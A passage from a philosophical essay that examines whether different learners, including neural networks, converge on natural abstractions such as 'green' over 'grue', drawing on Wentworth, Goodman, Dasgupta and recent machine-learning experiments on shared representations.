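This is the best evidence here that agreement can come from human data instead of the world, but it has limits. The comparison between languages is within a single model, so it doesn't show separate learners converging. The models also contain more information about colour than the low scores suggest. Loyola and colleagues used a simple classifier on one model's internal states to tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

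To test whether learners agree because they share a world or because they share human data, researchers would need learners whose data doesn't pass through human descriptions or human colour vision. One network could learn from the full absorption spectra of thousands of unlabelled minerals, and another from measurements of their chemical composition and crystal structure. Researchers could then test whether each network's internal states are enough to predict the other's measurements for new stones, and whether both networks separate chromium-bearing beryl from similar stones. People would still have chosen the minerals and built the instruments, but neither network could have learned the category from the word "emerald" or from pictures made for human eyes.

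## Whether learners must share goals and limits

Two learners with identical sensors may still sort the same data differently if they have different goals or if one has far more memory. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood treats this as a further reason to doubt that learners converge, and illustrates it with a small computer game.

### Two scoring rules for one board

The board is a 6-by-6 grid of squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, the player gets a score and the board resets to a random pattern. The halves rule gives a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. The rim rule gives a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the central 4-by-4 block.

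Harwood suspects that players who have to use short programs will form the groupings "top half" and "bottom half" under the halves rule, and "rim" and "centre" under the rim rule.

| Part of the board | Squares | Colour that scores under the halves rule | Colour that scores under the rim rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, rim | 10 | black | white |
| Top half, centre | 8 | black | black |
| Bottom half, rim | 10 | white | white |
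| Bottom half, centre | 8 | white | black |

Each half has 10 of its 18 squares on the rim, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. A board that scores a perfect 36 under one rule scores 18 under the other, the average for a random board.

Goals can therefore determine which groupings are useful. But the board is an odd test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If each square starts black or white by an independent coin toss, no part of the board helps to predict any other part, so there is no regularity for a natural latent to capture. The two players also agree about everything that will happen when someone moves the cursor or flips a square, even though they have different goals.

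### Learners with unlimited memory

A player with enough memory doesn't need to group the squares. It can store a separate instruction for each square in each colour, such as "if the cursor is on the third square of the top row and that square is white, flip it". This lookup table has 72 entries. A player who groups the squares needs four instructions and a definition of the two halves. Both play perfectly, but on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares the table would need two million entries, while the player who groups squares would still need four instructions.

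In one sense the table does contain the grouping, because anyone who read through it could list the squares it turns black and see that they make up the top half. The theorem about natural latents guarantees only that the grouping is present in this sense, since it allows for a learner who memorises everything. Harwood objects to the stronger claim that learners will use the grouping.

A learner can also have too little capacity. Harwood suggests that a tarantula would not form a concept of Bulgaria even if someone showed it lectures on Bulgarian history. So the claim about use applies to learners with enough capacity to form a summary, but not enough to do without one. The upper limit is easy to accept, because a one-carat emerald has more than 10²¹ atoms and no realistic learner could keep a table of their arrangements. The lower limit matters more, because most animals lack the capacity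 to form many of the concepts people use.

### The honeybee dance

Honeybees dance to signal where food is. Bees that collect nectar benefit from recognising the dance for flowers 40 metres away, but most people have no use for it, and researchers took years to decode it. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that people can now learn what the dance means from a short description, even though their brains are very different from a bee's. Harwood answers that people learn this only if they want to understand bees, so they don't converge on it by default.

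A commenter on the essay distinguishes distance, which is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, from the metre, which is not. Other cultures have measured in cubits or yards, but they would all agree that trees are taller than grass. Bees don't use metres either. One subspecies switches to the "waggle" form of the dance when food is more than about 40 metres away, a threshold that may be peculiar to bees.

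The commenter concedes that some categories are artificial, so a defender needs a way to identify the natural ones beyond checking which learners share them. Colour words may combine both kinds. The light a stone absorbs is natural, like distance, while the exact border between green and blue is more like the point at which bees change their dance, which is artificial.

### Goals that require general ability

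Wentworth denies that learners need similar goals. In the comments on the essay, he says that one of the clearest ways to refute his hypothesis would be to find that learners with different goals fail to converge. He does require that the goals reward general-purpose ability and that the learners achieve it. One of his examples is a game in which players learn the winning condition only near the end. Until then, they do best by gathering resources and information and building versatile tools, which will help whatever the condition turns out to be.

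In his view, a fully general learner must be able to use nearly all of the discrete set of natural abstractions in its environment, though it may learn some of them only when it needs them. A narrower learner typically uses a subset, and narrow learners with similar goals use similar subsets.

On this reply, narrow learners can still end up with different concepts, as the two players do. The reply also changes what we should expect general learners to share. Suppose a player explores the board before hearing the scoring rule, and the rule could reward any of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible patterns. No grouping of squares helps with all of them. The player would do best to learn how the cursor and the flips work, and form groupings only after hearing the rule. General players would then share a model of how the board works, but not a fixed list of groupings.

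Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. They considered agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n steps, and whose chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, the agent's choices reveal an estimate of P with an error of at most

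√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To estimate P, the probability that an action has a given result, the method offers the agent a choice between two goals. One is to get that result at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other is to get it more than k times. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely, so the value of k at which its choice changes gives a rough estimate of P. If P is one half and the agent's chance of achieving a goal is always within 10% of the best possible (δ = 10%), the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001. Agents that care only about the next step don't need a model of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about P.

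The theorem supports Wentworth's claim that broad goals force learners to represent how their environment works. However, the theorem assumes that the states are given in advance, that their transition probabilities never change, and that an agent can get from any state to any other. These assumptions exclude grue. If emeralds were grue, a miner's chance of finding a green one would change at T. Adding the date to each state's description wouldn't help, because nobody can return to a date before T.

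Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and observe their surroundings imperfectly. The goals in the extended theorem still concern the real states of the world. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only what it observes, such as a sensor reading, can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Such an agent may therefore have less reason to converge with others, however many steps its goals involve.

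### Networks trained on different tasks

Researchers can test these ideas by giving similar neural networks different training tasks. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) used the map coordinates of 5,075 real cities to set geometric questions, such as how far apart two cities are or what angle three cities form. The networks were given code numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, but never the coordinates. Park trained networks on different selections of the seven kinds of question.

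Networks trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities in very different ways. Even excluding one kind of question that networks couldn't learn on its own, some pairs scored as low as 0.48 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. But a simple calculation could recover the cities' coordinates from every single-task network that had learned its task, so these networks contained much the same information about the cities and differed in how they arranged it. Among networks trained on two kinds of question, every pair that Park compared scored above 0.84, and agreement was high even between networks with no kind of question in common.

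*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that an ideal classifier must encode an estimate of all the underlying variables once it has at least as many suitably varied tasks as there are variables. Both results fit Wentworth's reply well, but the tasks were all about the same variables. A network that only had to report whether a city's code number was odd would not need to learn where the city was.

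Even learners with the same goal can group things differently if they learn in different ways. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to reach the goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices, and both succeeded. The networks had the same design apart from their final outputs. One learned to estimate how much reward each action would lead to, while the other mainly learned which action to take.

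The network that estimated rewards represented two positions as similar when they played equivalent roles in the maze, as 2.4% of pairs did. The network that learned actions represented two positions as similar when the same move was best in both, as it was for 30% of pairs. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best move also had equivalent roles, so the two networks grouped positions quite differently. In tests on some Atari games, Halvagal and colleagues found that methods whose groupings reflected the structure of the environment transferred better to new tasks, which is some evidence that broader demands favour such groupings.

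Wentworth's claim that narrow learners use a subset of the natural abstractions looks less secure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. When they gave a learner the planets' masses, positions and velocities directly, the same procedure recovered the correct law each time. The orbit network seems to have relied on a patchwork of rules that worked for its task. Wentworth meant his claim about subsets to cover narrow learners, so it isn't enough for him to reply that the network wasn't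 a general one.

### When learners have to predict each other

The commenter who distinguished distance from the metre also suggests having the halves player and the rim player use the same board at the same time. They would agree about 18 squares and fight over the other 18, which are the rim squares in the top half and the central squares in the bottom half. To predict which of its moves the opponent will undo, the halves player has to learn which squares are disputed. It can then work out the rim and the centre by combining this with its own grouping. So each player, if capable enough, would learn the other's grouping without sharing the other's goal.

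This is a good answer to Harwood's claim that players need similar goals to have similar concepts. But the commenter grants that the groupings come from the scoring rules. They are natural only if the environment includes players who use them, and not just the board. A player who never meets the opponent has no reason to learn the opponent's grouping.

In the same way, English speakers living among speakers of the grue language would learn "grue" to understand their neighbours. They would then share the concept but could still expect the next emerald to be green.

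### One particle in a gas

Martín Soto, another AI alignment researcher, challenged Wentworth with the example of a learner that cares only about where one particular gas particle will be. Pressure seems useless to this learner, because the particle could be anywhere in the box at any given pressure. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume are still the right summary for the problem.

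We can see why by calling the learner's measurements X, the full state of the gas much later Y, and the summary S. Collisions magnify small errors so quickly that, once the learner knows S, the rest of X provides almost no further information about Y. The particle's later position is one part of Y, which we can write as f(Y). A part can't reveal more about X than the whole does, so

I(X; f(Y) | S) ≤ I(X; Y | S) ≈ 0.

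No measurement in X beyond the summary S would improve the prediction, but S may contain more than the learner needs. The learner's best forecast is that the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, which requires only the box's shape and size. A learner who cared about the particle's speed would also need the temperature. Soto was therefore right that pressure doesn't help to locate the particle, and Wentworth was right that the learner has nothing better to track. Goals affect how much of the summary a learner keeps, but they can't add details that the learner can't measure.

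Whether it is useful to track an individual particle depends on how precisely a learner can measure and how far ahead it needs to predict. If each collision multiplies an error in direction by ten, as in the billiard-ball example, a learner needs to know the starting directions to roughly 100 decimal places to predict the particle's direction after 100 collisions. Ordinary measurements are enough to predict one or two collisions ahead, and over that span a learner who cares about the particle should track it individually.

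The example supports the case for colour less well than the case for energy. Measurements of one particle in a gas soon become useless, but an emerald keeps its colour for years, so someone who cares about a single stone can look at it once and predict its colour next year without learning anything about what emeralds have in common.

### The cost of tracking grue

Wentworth also argues for convergence based on how much computation and data reasoning takes. A learner could simulate every atom instead of using summaries, and it would be correct, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data. Using a summary that doesn't match the world would take little of either but lead to mistakes. He thinks that reasoning correctly with little computation and data uses natural abstractions.

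This is a strong argument against simulating every atom but a weak one against grue, because grue also takes little computation or memory. To apply "grue", a learner with an ordinary colour sensor needs a clock and has to remember T, which takes about 15 bits if T is a day in the next century. That is more than "green" requires, but tiny compared with what tracking atoms would take.

The extra resources a learner needs also depend on its sensor. A learner whose sensor outputs "grue" and "bleen" directly can apply those words without a clock, and needs the date only to work out which stones are green. Any grue sensor we know how to build would contain a clock, but counting that clock as an extra resource assumes that pigments and circuits will work the same way after T, so it is open to the same doubt as the appeal to an animal's internal clock.

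A more basic problem is that a rule needing few resources is no use unless it is also correct. Gwen's rule is to expect green emeralds, and Bruno's is to expect green ones before T and blue ones afterwards. Both need few resources, but if emeralds are grue, Gwen's leads to mistakes. We would have to know the colour of emeralds after T to say which rule is correct.

### Caring about a predicate and projecting it

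Goals can give a learner a reason to track a predicate (to record which things it applies to) without giving the learner a reason to project it.

Suppose a bookmaker will pay £100 if a certain buried emerald is grue. Every emerald so far has been green, and there is a 70% chance that someone will examine this one before T. Gwen and Bruno both expect it to be green if someone does. If nobody does, Gwen thinks there is a 1% chance that it is blue, and Bruno thinks the chance is 99%. The bet is therefore worth £70.30 to Gwen and £99.70 to Bruno.

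Both now have the same financial reason to care about grue. But the bet gives Gwen no reason to change her forecast of the stone's colour, which she needs to work out what the bet is worth. The goal determines the value of each outcome, but the probabilities come from the learner's predictive distribution.

People use dated categories all the time for practical reasons. A rail pass valid until 31 March opens the station gate every day that month. Its owner has good reason to track whether the pass is valid, but 31 days of success are no reason to expect the gate to open on 1 April. The owner predicts what will happen from the date on the pass and from knowing what happens to people with expired passes. "Valid" is a useful category even though its past instances don't support extending it beyond the date.

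Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested whether neural networks retain a feature that affects rewards but does not help prediction. The networks saw small pictures with a moving but predictable background and a patch in one corner. The patch took one of two values at random at every step, so its current value carried no information about the next one. An action earned a reward only if it matched the current value. Networks trained only to predict their own next internal state discarded the patch. A simple classifier could identify its value from their internal states 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the training also used rewards, the figure rose to 100%, and it was still 77% when only one step in fifty had a reward label.

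## Whether agreement among learners makes a predicate objective

Suppose defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can answer the doubts about senses and goals, and every capable learner does end up expecting the emeralds still in the ground to be green. Whether that makes green objectively the right predicate to project depends on what "objective" means. It could mean that observers agree on the answer, that the answer is the same in every language, that it holds independently of any observer, or that people ought to believe it. We have assumed the first, so the remaining question is how far it supports the other three.

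### What agreement can establish

Agreement among learners can easily show that a prediction doesn't depend on language. If learners who are native speakers of the grue language also expect the buried stones to be green, then vocabulary makes no difference to the prediction.

Agreement among learners doesn't imply that a predicate is independent of them. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, describes two ways in which a judgement can depend on the people who make it. Its truth can depend on them, as when someone calls asparagus tasty, or its truth can be independent of them while its concepts reflect their interests. Whether a footballer is offside depends only on where the players are standing, so all competent referees could agree about it. But people invented the offside rule to make a game they enjoy, and the 1866 version used the third-last opponent,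 whereas the current version uses the second-last.

Dasgupta also counts a judgement as subjective if it reflects a feature that every possible thinker has. Suppose nobody could think about space without thinking of it as Euclidean. Everyone would then agree that space is Euclidean, but only because thinking requires it. Likewise, all capable learners might project green because of how learning works, whatever colour the buried emeralds are.

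Agreement can still be evidence about the world. Suppose ten learners independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 90% chance of being right. If all ten answer "yes", the odds in favour of "yes" rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared bias makes them all answer "yes" regardless of the truth, the factor falls to about 36, which is still substantial.

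For emeralds the factor is 1, because Gwen's and Bruno's hypotheses imply the same records until T. Learners would receive the same data and reach the same verdicts whichever hypothesis was true. Their agreement before T therefore adds no evidence about late emeralds beyond the records themselves. This also limits how much their agreement should influence what anyone believes. It is often sensible to defer to learners with a good record, but before T no learner has a record on late emeralds.

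### Convergence and entrenchment

Goodman's entrenchment depends on what one linguistic community has projected. Appealing instead to convergence, or what all capable learners would project, makes projectibility depend less on historical accident. Critics of Goodman complained that "grue" would now be projectible if earlier generations had used it. But if every capable learner comes to project "green", a capable community that started with "grue" would eventually project "green" too.

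But neither kind of agreement explains why predictions succeed. The colour of a buried emerald depends on its chromium and crystal structure, and would be the same whatever anyone thought. If emeralds keep to one colour, that explains why predictions of green come true, and it may also explain why learners favour green. Agreement among learners would then be an effect of what makes green projectible, rather than its cause.

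A defender could instead define a projectible predicate as one that capable learners project. That would be Goodman's theory with a larger community. Goodman accepted that entrenchment makes categories right, but anyone who hopes that green is objectively projectible needs learners to project it because it is the right category.

Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, finds a similar problem in Gärdenfors's theory, which represents natural properties as convex regions of a mental space. Scholz reconstructs the theory as an argument that convex concepts are the ones people project, that they have worked best in reasoning, and that they have worked because they are natural. The last step is meant to add a justification Goodman lacked. But Gärdenfors explains naturalness by how minds have adapted to practical problems, and holds that evolution connects the mind to the world. If adapting well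 just means predicting well, then saying that these concepts worked because they are natural only repeats that they worked.

A concept can help people survive even if it often leads them to false predictions. Someone who treats most mushrooms as poisonous will often be wrong but may live longer than someone who is usually right. This difference between survival and accuracy keeps the explanation from being circular, but it also makes survival a weaker reason to trust a concept's predictions. Scholz concludes that conceptual spaces justify reasoning only by its usefulness so far, which Hume and Goodman could already appeal to. The same conclusion applies to agreement among learners if they settle on green only because evolution or training rewarded it.

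To remedy this, Scholz adds real kinds in nature. This move relies on the "no miracles" argument, associated with Hilary Putnam, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories captured nothing about how the world is. The argument explains well why green has worked so far, but predictions of green would have worked equally well until now if emeralds were grue. We need a standard for good explanations to prefer the one that says emeralds are simply green, and Bruno can ask why that standard should apply to the late stones.

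### The meaning of "capable"

The claim that capable learners converge may also be less informative than it sounds, depending on how we decide which learners are capable.

| What makes a learner capable | Could Bruno qualify? | What follows for convergence on green |
|---|---|---|
| It projects the predicates that work, both before and after T | Only if emeralds are grue | True by definition if green works |
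| Its predictions have been accurate so far | Yes | Bruno is a counterexample |
| It has a large memory, reasons quickly and uses good instruments | Yes | Bruno is a possible counterexample |
| It does well at many unrelated tasks | Yes, if he agrees with Gwen about everything except late emeralds | Bruno is a possible counterexample |

The first definition makes the argument circular. We would have to know that predictions using "green" succeed after T before we could say which learners were capable, so their agreement couldn't help us find out whether those predictions succeed.

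Peter Strawson's answer to Hume has a similar weakness. In 1952 he argued that relying on induction is part of what "reasonable" means. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, imagines a society whose members, each time they see a black raven, become more confident that the next one won't be black. They could define "reasonable" to fit their own practice, so the definition alone doesn't favour our practice over theirs. Bruno could likewise reserve the word "capable" for learners who expect blue emeralds after T.

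Wentworth's own requirement, that learners achieve general-purpose ability, is closest to the last row of the table and isn't circular. Researchers can test whether learners that meet it converge. Most learners that evolution or engineers produce would probably converge on projecting green, since a learner like Bruno needs a special exception for one kind of stone and one date. But this result would describe the learners our world tends to produce, and Bruno would have predicted the same result for every test before T.

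### Properties of the system or common ground between agents

In *The Plan*, a 2025 update on his research, Wentworth locates the objectivity in the physical system. He holds that it is "a property of the physical gas" that its energy, volume and number of particles can summarise it, whether the observer is a human, a superintelligence or an alien.

In the example of the box of mixed argon, a learner with a mass spectrometer needs an extra number in its summary. This complicates Wentworth's view but doesn't refute it. Once we specify what a learner can measure, the physics of the gas determines which summary is enough, regardless of the learner's opinions or vocabulary. A learner with different instruments could confirm this.

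Abram Demski, who wrote *Condensation*, reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory "too objective" because it suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat's aim is intersubjective: he looks for what agents have in common without assuming that any representation is correct for all of them. But Demski points out that when the conditions of Eisenstat's theory hold, there is a correct set of latents up to isomorphism, meaning that any two correct sets differ only in how they express the same information.

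*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, a 2026 post, gives an example in which a program generates 36 points on a plane. The points always fall into four clusters, which form two groups. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. It describes the whole set without waste, but it does badly on questions about a few points, because answering them requires information about many others. A model with separate latents for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' shape does much better. One point is enough to locate its cluster's centre fairly accurately, so two agents who organise the data well should both have information about the centres. The post calls concepts "more objective" when agents built in different ways would be expected to share them.

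Both agents in this example know the distribution from which the program draws the points, but Gwen and Bruno disagree about the distribution for emeralds. If each were certain of their own distribution, the correct latent would be the batches' colour for Gwen and their grue status for Bruno, as in the natural latent test.

So Demski is right that condensation gives more than common ground. A lone agent could still work out the correct latents for its own questions and probabilities. We would still need the true distribution to get a fact about emeralds, which is what Wentworth wants.

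### Averaging over observers

Soto, who raised the example of the single gas particle, suggested as a compromise that we call a property natural if it is a good summary on average, across most observers and goals. He added that deciding what "on average" means would be tricky, and that the definition would be of little use if observers differed greatly.

The first problem is serious for grue. Suppose we average the predictions of learners like Gwen and learners like Bruno, giving weight w to Gwen's kind and 1 − w to Bruno's. After a green early batch, the average probability that the late batch is green is

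0.99w + 0.01(1 − w).

This is about 89% if w is 0.9 and about 11% if w is 0.1. With equal weights it is exactly 50%, and the averaged distribution treats the two batches as unrelated, so they no longer share even an approximate summary. Green is more probable only if learners who project green get more than half the weight.

Counting every possible learner equally leads to a tie, because each learner who expects green has a counterpart who makes the same predictions before T and swaps green and blue afterwards. Counting only actual learners gives green a huge majority, but this just measures entrenchment by the number of learners who use a predicate. It would also make the answer depend on population sizes. Insects far outnumber people, so counting individuals would favour categories suited to insect eyes.

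Weighting learners by how likely physical processes are to produce them is more promising. Learners with a built-in switch at T are harder to produce, so this favours green without simply counting learners. But it again assumes that the physics of pigments, nerves and circuits stays the same after T. If we may assume that, we could make the same assumption about emeralds directly and leave out the observers. Averaging is still a reasonable way to measure how widely useful a concept is, which was closer to Soto's purpose.

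### Dasgupta's challenge

Even if green is natural in every sense of the word, it is unclear why anyone should care. Dasgupta, in *Realism and the Absence of Value*, calls this the problem of missing value. Philosophers such as Lewis and Theodore Sider hold that some properties are natural and that good theories should use them. Dasgupta answers that giving a property the honorific "natural" doesn't show that it should guide our thinking.

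For any ranking that puts green above grue, there is another that puts grue above green. Dasgupta calls the properties at the top of the second ranking "gratural", and imagines a community, the Gruesters, who prefer them. If we object that it is right to use natural properties, the Gruesters can reply that it is "gright" to use gratural ones, where "gright" has the role in their thinking that "right" has in ours. Dasgupta argues that only a basic normative fact, one that we can't explain in other terms, could make one ranking better than the other. He doubts that such facts exist, and suggests returning to Goodman's view that people impose categories on a world with no structure of its own.

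The same question arises for natural latents. Mediation and redundancy are well-defined properties of a variable, but their definitions don't explain why a learner should want variables that have them.

Andrews (2023) replies in *Realism and the Value of Explanation* that the value of natural properties may need no explanation. Andrews adds that Dasgupta faces the same demand, since an account based on people's preferences has to explain why preferences should guide theories. The point about where explanations end is fair, but the Gruesters could equally treat the value of gratural properties as basic. The reply therefore defends the realist's position without giving anyone else a reason to adopt it.

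Sider offers more of an explanation, which is that scientists should look for simple generalizations about natural properties because many such generalizations are true in our world. The Gruesters can construct a parallel claim, but Sider denies that every parallel threatens objectivity. Whether a green apple cocktail is a "martini" isn't an objective matter, because we could just as well have used the word more narrowly. But suppose there is one atom of lithium on Mars, and someone defines "lithium-minus" to cover all lithium except that atom. It is still an objective fact that there is lithium on Mars, because lithium-minus is a much less natural category than lithium. Sider treats the Gruesters' version of "ought" in the same way.

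This reply uses naturalness to defend the importance of naturalness. Sider accepts that it won't persuade Dasgupta, and aims only to show that a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced by the challenge.

For the emerald riddle, a simpler reply is that a learner who wants true predictions needs no further reason. If the next emerald is green, anyone who expected blue was wrong, whether or not their method was "gright". A jeweller who has promised a customer a green stone already has reason to care about what determines its colour.

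Dasgupta's main example doesn't immediately fit this reply, because nobody in it makes a false prediction. He defines a "gremerald" as an emerald first observed before 2050 or a sapphire not first observed by then. If all emeralds are green and all sapphires are blue, then all gremeralds are grue. Geologists who reported this would be making a true statement with very odd concepts.

Wanting true predictions still gives the team a reason to change its method. Every gremerald it examines before 2050 is an emerald, so its records contain no information about sapphires. If sapphires were red, the team would have the same records and would still conclude that the late gremeralds were blue, so its conclusion is true only by luck. A learner who wants to be right regularly has reason to avoid predicates that make its inferences depend on luck, even if it places no special value on naturalness.

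The reply doesn't show that it is better to study emeralds than gremeralds when studying either leads to true statements. Ordinary interests may settle that question, as Dasgupta thinks. The reply also gives Gwen no way to persuade Bruno before T, because Bruno wants true predictions too and believes that projecting grue will produce them.
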